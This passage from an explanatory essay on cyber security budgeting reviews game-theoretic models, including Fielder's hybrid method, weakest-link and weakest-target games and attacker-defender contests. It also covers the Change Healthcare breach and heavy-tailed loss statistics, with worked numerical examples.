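| Continuous scans | 18 | 28 |

Continuous scanning alone has a ceiling of 28. The firm does better by mixing the two, with monthly scans a quarter of the time, which brings the cost to 26 at both targets. The share of monthly scanning comes from the differences in damage between the targets at each level:

$$p = \frac{20 - 10}{(20 - 10) + (50 - 20)} = \frac{1}{4}$$

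The indirect cost doesn't appear in this formula because the firm picks its mixture to make the attacker indifferent between the targets, and slow computers don't affect the attacker's payoff. If continuous scanning cost 30 instead of 8, the best mixture would be the same and the ceiling would rise to 42.5. Once the cost reaches 40, continuous scanning is no longer worthwhile even against an attack on the database, and the firm should scan monthly.

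Fielder and colleagues interpret such a mixture as advice on how to divide scanning among devices. In their example, a firm applies real-time scanning to the most important 30% of its devices and regular scanning to the rest. That is sensible advice, but the game doesn't evaluate that plan, because it gives every target the same mixture. The invented firm could scan the database continuously and the website monthly, leaving losses of 10 and 20. That plan isn't available in the game, although it is better than the equilibrium as long as scanning the database alone costs the firm less than 6.

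### Choosing a package within the budget

As in the hospital model, the games give the firm a list of plans at different prices, and a knapsack then picks one plan per safeguard. Here, though, the knapsack minimises the largest remaining loss instead of the total:

$$\min \; \max_t \; R_t A_t \Big(1 - \sum_{\sigma} E_\sigma(t)\Big) \quad \text{subject to the budget}$$

$E_\sigma(t)$ is again the efficacy of the plan chosen for safeguard $\sigma$. Fielder and colleagues add the efficacies instead of multiplying the fractions of the loss that each safeguard leaves, so two safeguards that each remove 60% of a loss would together count as removing 120% of it.

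This formula omits the indirect cost because the games already include it. If several packages leave the same largest loss, the firm buys the cheapest to avoid paying for safeguards that don't reduce that loss.

Ties are common under a worst-target objective, because most purchases don't affect the worst target. Suppose the worst remaining loss is 30 and no available purchase reduces it. Under the tie-break, the firm then keeps the rest of its money, even if a cheap fix would halve another loss of 25. A firm could instead break ties by the second-largest loss, then the third, and so on. The largest loss would be the same, but the firm would use the leftover money to reduce other losses.

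### Three methods on one case study

Fielder and colleagues compare three ways of choosing a package. The full game treats each affordable package as one move for the firm, and its solution can be a random choice among packages. The pure knapsack picks a single level for each safeguard and adds the indirect cost to the damage. The hybrid is the two-stage method described above.

The case study has seven safeguards, twelve vulnerabilities and three depths, which makes 36 possible targets. The safeguards come from a list published by SANS, a security training organisation, and the vulnerabilities from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. Fielder and colleagues derived the threat values, efficacies and prices from the catalogue's scores. A firm would have to supply the impacts and indirect costs itself, according to its own priorities. All seven safeguards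 at their highest levels cost 82 units. With a budget of 18, the three methods recommend these levels:

| Method | Device inventory | Software inventory | Secure configuration | Flaw scanning and repair | Malware defences | Application security | Administrator privileges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Pure knapsack | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
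| Full game (41.3%) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Full game (35.5%) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Full game (23%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The full game also gives a fourth package a probability of 0.1%. Fielder and colleagues worry that a firm could misapply such a complicated recommendation and end up less safe than with a simpler plan.

Each method's score is the expected damage at the weakest target. At low budgets the full game generally does best, because it can combine packages in any proportion while the other methods must settle on one plan per safeguard. Between budgets of 27 and 32 the full game falls behind. At high budgets the hybrid does best, and neither of the other methods fully covers the weakest target even with the maximum budget.

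Indirect cost explains the reversal. When Fielder and colleagues set it to zero, the hybrid and the pure knapsack gave identical results, and the full game was never worse than either. When they raised it, the full game and the pure knapsack performed increasingly worse than the hybrid. At a budget of 18, the hybrid's package contains no mixtures and was therefore also available to the pure knapsack, so the two methods differ there only in how they count the indirect cost.

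The hybrid weighs each safeguard's indirect cost in a game where that safeguard is the firm's only defence. Suppose a target has an expected loss of 50, and each of two independent safeguards removes 60% of it at an indirect cost of 20. In its own game, each safeguard removes 30 for a cost of 20 and looks worthwhile. Using both leaves a loss of 8 and costs 40, a total of 48, while using one leaves a loss of 20 and costs 20, a total of 40. The hybrid would buy both if the budget allowed, while the full game would buy only one. On a score that counts only damage, the hybrid does better, with 8 against 20, although its firm is worse off overall. The hybrid's lead at high budgets may therefore partly reflect a score that omits the cost the other two methods are designed to limit. Zhang and Malacaria avoid the problem by giving indirect cost a separate budget, which removes the need to convert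 lost working time into damage.

The full game's lead was also smaller in the published version. *Decision support approaches for cyber security investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2016) repeated the comparison with thirteen vulnerabilities. The full game was again better at low budgets, but all three methods eventually reached a similar level of damage.

The 2016 paper adds a larger case with 27 safeguards and 36 attacks, including phishing and network attacks. A full game would have about $10^{15}$ packages, far too many to solve, so only the hybrid was practical. The paper compares the hybrid's choices with Cyber Essentials, the UK government's basic security advice for firms, which covers firewalls, access control, secure configuration, malware protection and patching. With the smallest budget, the hybrid chose four of these five and a cheap incident response policy. With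 a larger budget, it added access control.

At the largest budget, the hybrid left some money unspent because further safeguards would have disrupted work more than they reduced damage. When the researchers cut indirect costs to a tenth, the hybrid's recommended safeguards also included whitelisting (allowing only approved software and websites) and penetration testing.

Fielder and colleagues present the match with Cyber Essentials as support for their tool. The support is modest because the comparison is between two sets of expert judgements and involves no record of actual breaches. Patching, firewalls, malware protection and secure configuration also together cover every attack in the case, so a planner who added up the losses would probably buy them early too.

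Neither version reports the total loss over all targets, so a reader can't tell how much damage a firm accepts at other targets to better protect its weakest one. The model also covers only commodity attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which the attacker buys a ready-made tool and uses it against known flaws. Fielder and colleagues chose this limit because neither side then has a reason to invest heavily in undiscovered flaws.

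### When the attacker's gain differs from the firm's loss

The thief who sells stolen data for a tenth of its value, and so leaves the equilibrium unchanged, is one case of what Fielder and colleagues call a negative affine transformation. In general, whenever the firm loses $L$, the attacker gains

$$gL + h, \qquad g > 0$$

where $g$ and $h$ are the same for every target. The target with the largest $L$ also has the largest $gL + h$, so the attacker makes the same choices as before. The firm's own losses haven't changed either, so the equilibrium stays where it was.

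Another objection is that the zero-sum game credits attackers with a firm's indirect costs, from which they gain nothing. But the indirect cost is the same whichever target the attacker picks, so removing it from the attacker's payoff doesn't change the solution. Fielder and colleagues reply instead that the solution still holds if indirect cost is a straight-line function of damage. That condition is nearly impossible to meet, because in their model the indirect cost depends only on the level, while the damage also depends on the target.

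The argument fails if the attacker values the targets in different proportions from the firm. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) studies games of this kind. Los Angeles airport police and the US Federal Air Marshals have used them to randomise patrols, and the deployed versions aren't zero-sum.

In one example, a single guard protects three sites that are equally attractive to the attacker. Catching the attacker is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the defender, depending on the site, and missing the attacker is worth 0. To minimize the attacker's best expected payoff, the guard should spend a third of the time at each site. To maximize the defender's worst-case expected payoff, the guard should spend 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time at the sites, in that order, which guarantees the defender an average of at least 6/11. The equal split guarantees only 1/3.

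Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in this class of games the defender's equilibrium plans are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. In a zero-sum game those plans also minimize the defender's worst-case loss, but in the example they don't. A firm that wants a ceiling on its losses should therefore calculate it from its own losses, not the attacker's gains. Many of Korzhyk and colleagues' other results on such games no longer hold when an attacker can hit several targets at once.

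### The charge of pessimism

Under the worst-target objective, a firm rejects cheap fixes away from the worst target, as the earlier $1,000 example showed. Critics object that the objective can also lead a firm to spend heavily on a target that is hard to protect. Suppose a firm has $50,000 and eleven targets. One is an ageing machine with an expected loss of 100, which the whole budget would reduce only to 95. Each of the other ten has an expected loss of 90, which $5,000 would cut to 10. Under the worst-target objective, the firm spends everything on the old machine, which lowers its largest expected loss by 5 and leaves a total expected loss of 995. Protecting the other ten instead would leave a total of 200.

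The reply is that a total counts damage that a single attacker can't do all at once. An attacker who studies the firm and strikes once will choose the old machine under either plan, causing a loss of 95 under the first and 100 under the second. Fixing the other ten targets doesn't reduce that loss. It helps a great deal against an attacker who picks a target at random, with all eleven equally likely, because a single attack then causes an average loss of about 90 under the first plan and 18 under the second.

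The reply is sound, but in this example the firm pays heavily for a small improvement in the worst case. A manager could reasonably accept a worst-case loss of 100 and buy the cheap fixes instead.

Fielder and colleagues' model is less pessimistic than their argument, because each loss includes a threat value, which they say can represent how often attackers exploit a flaw. If the attacker is free to choose the target, this counts the attacker's choice twice, as Panda and colleagues' games do. A ceiling on loss calculated this way depends on a forecast of how often attackers will exploit a flaw, which a defender who protects the worst target hoped to avoid making.

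The guarantee still holds if the threat value measures how easily an attack succeeds instead of how often it happens. The larger case in the 2016 paper comes closer to this, since its scores reflect how easily attackers can find, obtain and carry out each attack.

### Worst cases when the estimates are uncertain

Even a ceiling that needs no attack probabilities relies on estimates of impact and efficacy. Fielder, König and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments*, tested how much errors in such estimates matter. They replaced each efficacy with a bell curve around its most likely value and chose among ten safeguards at five budgets. As the uncertainty rose from 0 to 25%, the recommended packages changed but the expected damage barely did. With a budget of 15, one minor safeguard replaced another, and the average damage changed by no more than 1 point on a scale of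 100.

That is more reassuring for a planner who adds up losses than for one who defends the worst target. The 2017 formula, as printed, averages the remaining losses over the targets, although the text describes maximising a minimum. Errors at different targets tend to cancel in an average, but a maximum can depend on the estimate for a single target, so an error in that estimate directly changes the result.

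Zhang and Malacaria looked for plans that hold up when the efficacies are wrong. They consider many scenarios, each with its own set of possible efficacies. A plan's regret in a scenario is its risk divided by the lowest risk that any affordable plan could have achieved there. The minmax regret method picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. They compare it with a method that multiplies a plan's risks across all the scenarios and picks the smallest product. An invented case with two plans and three scenarios shows how the methods can disagree:

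| | Risk in scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Largest regret | Average risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan P | 10% | 10% | 30% | 2.1 | 16.7% |
| Plan Q | 20% | 20% | 14% | 2.0 | 18% |

Minmax regret selects Q because P does badly in the third scenario, while the product method selects P. In Zhang and Malacaria's simulations, the product method had the lowest average risk, and they conclude that minmax regret is often too pessimistic. However, comparing averages favors the product method, since minmax regret gives up average performance to protect against the worst scenario. Both methods also assume the worst case about the attacker, who always takes the best route through the network, so Zhang and Malacaria relax only the pessimism about the estimates.

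The defender may also be unsure what the attacker wants. In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) assume that the defender knows only a range for the attacker's gain at each target. Fielder and colleagues drew on this approach. In an invented example, an analyst can watch one of three systems at a time, and an attack on a watched system fails.

| System | Firm's loss | Attacker's gain |
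| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment records | 10 | 8 to 12 |
| Staff accounts | 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Research archive | 30 | 1 to 3 |

Suppose the analyst divides the time equally between the payment records and the staff accounts. An attack on the payment records succeeds half the time, so the attacker's expected gain there is at least 4. The archive is never watched, but it offers at most 3, so no attacker whose gains lie within these ranges would choose it. The staff accounts offer up to 5 and remain a possible choice. Kiekintveld and colleagues call the targets that could be an attacker's best choice the potential attack set, and the defender minimises the largest loss within that set. With this split, the largest loss is 5. A defender who ignored the attacker's gains would have the analyst watch the archive 71% of the time, and the largest loss would be about 8.6.

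Their method partly answers the charge of pessimism, because the defender stops protecting targets that no plausible attacker wants. In 200 randomly generated games, defenders who allowed for wider ranges of attacker gains did slightly worse when the gains matched the original estimates, but had better guarantees when they differed. The method is also fast enough for games with 10,000 targets.

The guarantee depends on the ranges being right. If thieves who can't sell the archive realize they can lock it and demand a ransom, their gain could rise far above 3, and the firm would lose 30 on an unmonitored system.

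## Systems in which one breach is enough

In a weakest-link system, a firm loses everything if any one target is breached, whereas under the worst-target objective it loses only what the attacker reaches at the chosen target. A firm with a weakest-link system is therefore safe only if every target withstands attack.

### Protection that everyone shares

Economists studied this situation before computer security researchers did. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared ways in which individual contributions combine into a shared good. His best-known example is a low, circular island where each resident builds a stretch of dike. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so its height determines everyone's protection. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule. He contrasted it with the usual assumption that contributions add up, and with a best-shot rule, under which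 only the largest contribution counts.

People who pay for shared protection themselves usually buy too little, because they ignore the benefit to others. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and larger under the best-shot rule. On an island where each resident maintains part of the dike, nobody can leave the work to a neighbour, because the neighbour's high dike doesn't stop water from coming over their own. Hirshleifer used this to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since the community's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

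Real systems often fall somewhere between the extremes. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to the earlier paper, wrote the cases between adding up and weakest link as

$$X = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_I x_I$$

where the contributions $x$ run from the smallest to the largest and the weights $w$ fall along the way. If every weight is 1, the contributions simply add up. If the first weight is 1 and the others are 0, only the smallest contribution counts.

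### Reliability when each owner decides alone

In Varian's model of a shared computer system, owner $i$ puts in effort $x_i$ at a cost of $c_i$ per unit, and gains $v_i$ if the system works. The owner's expected payoff is

$$P(F)\,v_i - c_i x_i$$

where $F$ is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts, and $P$ is the probability that the system works. More effort raises $P$, but at a diminishing rate.

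When security depends on the sum of the owners' efforts, each owner wants a certain level of total effort and stops contributing once the others have supplied it. The owner with the highest ratio of benefit to cost wants the most, so that owner does all the work and the others free ride. The best-shot case has the same outcome. In the weakest-link case, no owner gains by doing more than the least active one, so they all choose the same level, which can be no higher than the owner with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost wants.

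Suppose three companies share a network that is worth 100 to each of them while it works. It fails with probability $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is either the sum of their efforts or the smallest of them. A unit of effort costs the companies 5, 10 and 20 respectively. A company deciding alone would add effort until the probability of failure fell to its unit cost divided by 100. If $F$ is the sum, the first company reduces the probability to 5% and the others do nothing. If $F$ is the smallest effort, the third company stops at 20%, and the other two have no reason to go further.

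| Chance that the network fails | Efforts add up | Smallest effort decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies, each deciding alone | 5% | 20% |
| One planner deciding for all three | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| A fourth company joins, with a cost of 40 | 5% | 40% |
| A fourth company joins, with a cost of 2 | 2% | 20% |

Even a planner who minimises the companies' combined costs and losses accepts more failures in the weakest-link case, because every company has to pay for each improvement.

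Varian's result about size follows from the last two rows, in which the companies again decide alone. As more owners join, the lowest cost among them can only fall and the highest can only rise. Larger systems are therefore more reliable if efforts add up and less reliable if the smallest effort decides. This result requires owners with different costs. Varian found that if all owners are identical, their number makes no difference in the weakest-link case, and they choose the planner's level without being told to.

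That last finding depends on the owners reaching the best of many equilibria. In the example, 20% is the lowest failure rate the three companies can sustain. Any smaller common effort, including none, is also an equilibrium, since nobody gains by protecting a network that others leave open. Varian thinks the best equilibrium is the natural one because every owner prefers it. It is the only equilibrium if the owners move one after another, because the first knows that the second will match any reasonable effort. The experiments in *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989) strongly confirmed the theory when players took turns, but players who chose at the same time made only partial progress towards the ideal.

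Many owners may do much worse when they choose at the same time. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang also let each owner limit the damage from a breach by keeping good backups. Suppose an owner's expected loss is 100, full protection costs 20 and full backups cost 40. If everyone else protects at level $e$, matching them costs the owner $100 - 80e$ in protection and remaining expected loss. Protection is then better than backups only if $e$ is at least 0.75, and a single owner below that level is enough to make all the others switch to backups. If each of 100 owners has a 1% chance of neglecting protection altogether, the chance that at least one does is 63%. A company can order its own departments to protect their systems, but it has less control over the suppliers whose systems connect to its network.

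Varian also looked at who should pay when a shared system fails. If efforts add up, a court can fine the owner who could have prevented the failure most cheaply, and set the fine equal to the other owners' losses. In the weakest-link case, everyone's effort is necessary, but an owner who expects full compensation has no reason to make an effort. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, under which the court sets a standard of care and only owners who fall short of it pay.

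### Owners who only need to avoid being the easiest victim

In a weakest-target game, only the least protected machine suffers. Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria for Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* that separate owners in such a game never settle on fixed levels of protection if the attacker always succeeds. If nobody has any protection, one owner can escape by buying a tiny amount. If everyone has the same positive amount, they are all victims anyway, and each would save money by buying none. If the amounts differ, a better-protected owner can cut back and still have more protection than the least protected one.

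Identical owners have an equilibrium in which they choose their protection at random. Take ten companies, each of which stands to lose 100 on average if it is the least protected. Full backups cost 40 and full protection costs 50. In equilibrium, protection, backups and losses together cost each company 40 on average, or 400 for all ten. A planner would leave one company unprotected, buy backups for it, and have the other nine buy a minimal amount of protection, at a total cost just above 40. Johnson and colleagues call the unprotected company the sacrificial lamb. Grossklags and colleagues suggest replacing it with a honeypot, a decoy computer meant to attract intruders.

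The companies' extra spending achieves nothing for them as a group, because the attacker always finds a victim. The game can be even less stable when the owners differ. An owner with very cheap backups will pay for at most a little protection, so the others can avoid being attacked by buying slightly more. But then the first owner may as well buy none, which lets the others cut their protection to almost nothing, and a small purchase becomes attractive to the first owner again. Johnson and colleagues proved that some games of this kind have no equilibrium even if the owners randomise.

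A firm that owns all the machines is in the planner's position, so the theory recommends a decoy and very little protection elsewhere. That advice depends on the assumption about the attacker. When Grossklags and colleagues changed the model so that full protection could stop an attack, all the owners chose full protection as long as it cost no more than backups. And if the machines form a weakest-link system, an intruder can use a sacrificial machine on the same network to reach the others.

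### One defender against one attacker

Varian briefly considered an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. If effort costs the defender less than the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter an attack. Otherwise the defender has to spend as much as possible. In later models, both sides decide how to spread their effort across several targets.

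In Clark and Konrad (2007), *Asymmetric Conflict*, the defender has to hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. The chance of winning a front is a player's share of the total effort spent there, as in a lottery where each unit of effort buys a ticket. Let $v_D$ be the value to the defender of holding all $n$ fronts, and $v_A$ the value to the attacker of winning at least one. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, showed that the game has only one equilibrium. The attacker attacks every front. The defender protects every front equally if $v_D$ is at least $(n-1)v_A$, and otherwise sometimes gives up and protects none. The probability of giving up is

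$$1 - \frac{v_D}{(n-1)\,v_A}$$

With $v_D = 200$ and $v_A = 80$, a defender with four fronts protects none of them one time in six, and a defender with eleven fronts protects none three times in four. Protecting only some fronts would be a waste, because a defender who loses any one of them loses everything.

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, proved that if the side with more effort at a target always wins there, as in an auction, the attacker of a weakest-link network attacks at most one target. The defender can draw a random amount of effort and put that same amount on every target. An attacker who puts 30 units of effort on one target and 20 on another then succeeds only if the 30 would have been enough alone, so the 20 units add nothing.

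Kovenock and colleagues tested the auction and lottery versions on 96 students, with four targets, a defender's prize of 200 and an attacker's prize of 40 or 80. Under the auction rule, attackers hit at most one target 89% of the time with the small prize and 81% with the large one. With the large prize, attackers won 68% of the contests, close to the equilibrium prediction of about 69%. Under the lottery rule, the theory predicts that attackers will hit all four targets every time, but they did so in only 24% of cases with the small prize and 32% with the large one. In more than half the cases they hit one target or none.

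Attackers probably concentrated on one target because doing so feels natural when one success is enough. This mistake may have reduced their earnings. With the small prize, and excluding players who spent wildly, attackers who put everything on one target earned 3.83 tokens on average, while those who covered all four earned 6.66. With those players included, the gap almost disappeared.

The model can apply even where the targets have no physical connection. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, studied terrorists who can choose between conventional and suicide attacks, and again found that the terrorists hit at most one target. The paper quotes the IRA's statement after it bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying: "We only have to be lucky once." Voters may judge a government by whether it stops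 every attack, which would make its targets a weakest-link system. A company whose customers would leave after any breach is in a similar position, however well it separates its databases.

### What ten targets cost

The players in these games decide how much to spend. For fixed budgets, Paarporn and Marden restate a result for a defender with budget $X$, an attacker with budget $Y$ and $n$ targets, under the auction rule. The defender's chance of holding every target is

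$$1 - \frac{nY}{2X} \;\text{ if } X \ge nY, \qquad \frac{X}{2nY} \;\text{ if } X < nY$$

Each side has to keep to its budget only on average, so it can spend more on one occasion if it spends less on others.

To derive the first half of the formula, suppose the defender draws one amount uniformly between 0 and $2X/n$ and puts it on every target, so the total averages $X$. An attack of size $y$ within that range then succeeds with probability $ny/(2X)$ at any target. Splitting effort between targets doesn't help because only the largest attack matters. Since the attacker's effort averages $Y$, no attack plan can succeed with probability above $nY/(2X)$. The attacker achieves this probability by picking one target at random and sometimes not attacking at all.

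For a 90% chance of holding a single target, the defender needs $X = 5Y$, or five times the attacker's budget. For the same chance of holding all ten of ten targets, the defender needs $X = 50Y$. Paarporn and Marden also give the result for a defender who keeps the value of each target held, whatever happens to the others. That result doesn't depend on the number of targets. The table compares the two defenders when each has ten targets.

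| Defender's budget, as a multiple of the attacker's | Chance of holding all ten | Average share of value kept if the targets are separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25% | 90% |
| 10 | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 75% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 90% | 99% |

A defender with ten times the attacker's budget therefore does very well if a breach stays contained, but has only even odds if one breach spreads. The first column depends on the number of targets $n$ and the budget $X$ only through $n/X$, so removing half of the targets has the same effect as doubling the budget.

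The formula is too pessimistic for some kinds of protection. It counts the defender's cost separately for each target, but a software update or a stronger login system may cost little more for ten machines than for one. It also assumes that a unit of effort is equally effective for attacker and defender, and that the larger effort always wins. To set a budget from the formula, a security manager would need to know what the attacker can spend, but the advice about closing off ways in can be followed without knowing that.

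### When link-by-link rules fail

Gupta and Rana (2026), in *WLPA*, give a practical example of budgeting in a weakest-link system. A job on a distributed computer system sends data over many network links, and an eavesdropper who breaks any one of them has breached the job. An operator can protect a link at three levels. The highest uses quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys whose security relies on physics instead of hard mathematical problems. It needs expensive hardware, so only some links can have it. Operators commonly rank the links by traffic and upgrade the busiest.

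Gupta and Rana proved that funding the busiest links is the best plan if an upgrade costs the same on every link and risk depends only on traffic. Each upgrade then uses the same share of the budget, and the busiest link offers the largest reduction in the chance of a breach. The method fails if costs vary or if attackers look for weakly protected links. In their example, upgrades to busy links use up the budget and leave one quiet link at the lowest level, while a coordinated plan would have raised the quiet link too. The extra risk grows without limit as the example gets more lopsided, and no choice of weights in the link-by-link score removes it.

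Gupta and Rana's simulations are less dramatic. On four small network designs, with risk that followed traffic, a well-built link-by-link rule tied with the coordinated plan. A cruder rule that ranked links by traffic had a breach probability 55 to 65 times as high. Most of that gap probably arises because the coordinated plan gives nearly every link the middle level of protection, which the model makes a hundred times safer than the lowest. When risk no longer followed traffic, the coordinated plan reduced the breach probability by 12% to 19%. On a real network of 986 nodes, the reduction was at most 1.2%, and a job still had about an 82% chance of a breach under either method. Gupta and Rana assumed the break-in probabilities and modelled the traffic on that network, so these figures are better evidence about the method than about actual breaches.

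### Systems that contain a breach

In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Hoepman rejects the idea that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. He argues that good engineers build secure systems with spare strength rather than as chains, like an aircraft that can land after losing an engine. A burglar who breaks the weakest lock in a house still has to get past the alarm, and someone who gets through a company's firewall still faces network monitoring and the antivirus software on each computer. If a criminal clones a payment card, the issuer can spot the fraud in its records and block the card, which limits the damage. Hoepman compares such a system to a wall that attackers shoot at, whose holes are only occasionally big enough to crawl through.

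If a company has ten entry points, each with an independent 5% chance of a break-in over a year, the chance of at least one break-in is 40%. If a monitoring team catches four out of five intruders before they reach anything important, the chance of a serious breach falls to just under 10%. To get the same result by prevention alone, the company would have to cut the risk at every entry point from 5% to 1%.

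Kovenock and Roberson's model has a place for such defences. They also allow for redundant groups of targets, in which the attacker has to defeat every member to get through. In their measure of the defender's exposure, a weakest-link group of $n$ targets counts as $n$, while a redundant group of $n$ counts as only $1/n$:

$$\text{exposure} = \sum_{\text{weakest-link groups}} n_j \;+\; \sum_{\text{redundant groups}} \frac{1}{n_j}$$

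A system with ten doors that each lead straight inside has an exposure of 10. If each door instead has two defences and an intruder must beat both, the exposure is 5. Redundancy lowers exposure because the attacker has to spend effort on every defence in a group, while the defender needs only one to hold and can choose at random which to strengthen.

However, Hoepman's point is about properly designed systems, and a company may not have one. The second defence also has to fail independently of the first. If an intruder with a stolen administrator password can switch off the monitoring, the monitoring does not protect against that intruder. Whether one breach is enough depends on how the company has built and run its network, and its managers may not know the answer until a breach happens.

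### Change Healthcare

On 12 February 2024, criminals used compromised credentials to log in to a portal for remote access to desktops at Change Healthcare, a US health care clearinghouse owned by UnitedHealth Group. The portal didn't have multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The criminals then moved through Change's systems, copied data and, nine days after logging in, deployed ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, gave this account in written testimony to the Senate Finance Committee. According to Report on Patient Privacy (2024), the company's own policy required multi-factor authentication on the portal.

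Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* cites Witty's figure of more than 450,000 intrusion attempts a year against UnitedHealth. If those attempts were independent and equally dangerous, each would have to succeed less than once in four million tries for the company to have a 90% chance of a year without a break-in. Real attempts vary widely in how dangerous they are, and most probably have no chance of success, but a company facing so many will eventually have someone try the one entry point that lacks a second layer of protection.

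UnitedHealth kept the attack from spreading beyond Change but failed to contain it inside Change. Witty told the senators that his staff disconnected Change from everything else as soon as they knew of the attack, and that this "contained the blast radius to just Change". The rest of UnitedHealth and the providers connected to it were not infected. Inside Change, the intruders had nine days to get from the portal to the data, and by Witty's account the company apparently didn't notice them until the ransomware ran.

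The case also shows how planners can go wrong by valuing each target separately. A planner who valued the portal only as remote-access software would have assigned it a small expected loss and a low priority in the budget. To an attacker, it was worth as much as everything reachable from it, including the data of about a third of Americans. A second login step would have cost little by comparison.

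## Protecting the most valuable asset first

Under the most-valuable-asset rule, a planner at Change Healthcare could instead have started by identifying the systems whose loss would harm the company most, then protected whatever led to them. A planner who follows the rule strictly ignores how likely an attack is, which seems to waste information. Supporters answer that the worst losses don't average out with the others, and that estimates of likelihood are mostly guesswork anyway.

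### Losses that end the organisation

Suppose a clinic loses $50,000 to invoice fraud about four times a year, for an expected annual loss of $200,000. It also faces a 1% chance each year that an attacker destroys its patient records, which would cost $10 million and close the clinic, for an expected annual loss of $100,000. The clinic can halve either risk for the same price. Under the summed-loss objective, it should reduce the fraud, which saves $100,000 a year instead of $50,000. But it would then have an 18% chance of losing its records and closing within twenty years, compared with 9.5% if it protected the records. Adding up expected losses counts closure as a $10 million loss, although a closed clinic cannot earn the money back.

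Someone who adds up losses can reply that $10 million is too low. If closure would cost $30 million, counting the lost income and care of later years, then halving the risk saves $150,000 a year, and adding up losses also favours protecting the records. This reply works when whoever pays for security also bears the whole loss and can put a price on it. But the clinic's owners can't lose more than they own, and its patients bear the rest. Some managers will also refuse to weigh a patient's death against any amount of fraud. They are applying the most-valuable-asset rule in its pure form, which has the awkward consequence that even a tiny reduction in the worst risk justifies any sacrifice elsewhere.

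A compromise is to minimise the total while keeping the chance of ruin below some limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_x \sum_i R_i A_i\,(1 - E_i(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{ruin} \mid x) \le \varepsilon$$

With a 10% limit on the chance of ruin over twenty years, the clinic protects its records first and spends anything left on fraud. Applying the limit requires an estimate of that chance, but there is very little evidence to base one on when the attack is rare. If nobody has destroyed the clinic's records in the past twenty years, that history is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any annual probability up to about 14%, so the expected loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to $1.4 million a year. The clinic can estimate the cost of losing the records much more closely by listing what would stop working.

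If all targets are equally likely to be attacked, ranking them by value gives the same order as ranking them by expected loss. A planner who knows nothing about the probabilities could reasonably start by ranking targets by value. Small errors in the estimates can change the order of the expected losses, as with the ICT and clinical groups in the hospital example, and no hospital can estimate attack probabilities precisely enough to avoid such errors.

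### How unequal the losses are

The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) has some of the best public figures on losses. It covers more than 150,000 security incidents, although most of the records have no loss figure. Among losses recorded from 2015 to 2024, half were below $603,000, but the average was $14 million, about 23 times as high. One in twenty exceeded $32 million. In the 2024 figures, one loss in twenty was larger than the victim's annual revenue.

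Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 69,683 US insurance claims, of which 38,181 have recorded losses. Half exceeded $83,000, 10% exceeded $920,000, and 2.5% exceeded $5 million. Verizon reports medians because a few huge losses can distort an average. It says the average is in the seven figures but withholds the exact amount to keep language-model tools from picking it up and spreading it on social media.

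The two sources agree that losses are very unequal, but they disagree about how often a breach could ruin a firm. Among Verizon's firms with revenues below $25 million, the top 2.5% of losses came to more than 7% of revenue, which many firms could survive. Cyentia's figure of a full year's revenue would ruin most of them. Each source has a bias that could help explain the gap. Serious incidents are more likely to reach the public record, while insurance claims leave out uninsured losses, and policy limits cap some of the rest. When Cyentia tested the effect of sourcing on 2024 incidents, the median loss was $950,000 in its main records and $28.5 million among incidents found through news coverage.

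Losses like these have a heavy tail, so very large values are much more common than under a bell curve. As a rough model, suppose losses follow a lognormal curve (their logarithms follow a bell curve) that matches Cyentia's median and one-in-twenty figure. The average loss is then about $11 million, not far from the recorded $14 million. In this model, the costliest 5% of incidents account for about 78% of all the money lost, and nearly nine in ten incidents cost less than the average. The standard deviation is about 18 times the average, so a planner would need some 34,000 recorded losses to estimate the average with a typical error of 10%, far more than any single firm has.

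Other curves are worse. Under a Pareto curve, the chance that a loss exceeds $x$ is $(m/x)^a$, where $m$ is the smallest possible loss and a lower $a$ means a heavier tail. The average is

$$\frac{a}{a-1}\,m \quad \text{for } a > 1$$

and it is infinite if $a$ is 1 or less. At $a = 1.2$ the average is $6m$, and at $a = 1.1$ it is $11m$. An error of 0.1 in $a$, which is easy to make with a few hundred losses, therefore nearly doubles the expected loss. A firm can't actually lose an infinite amount, but a planner who caps the losses has to choose the cap, and the average then depends on that choice.

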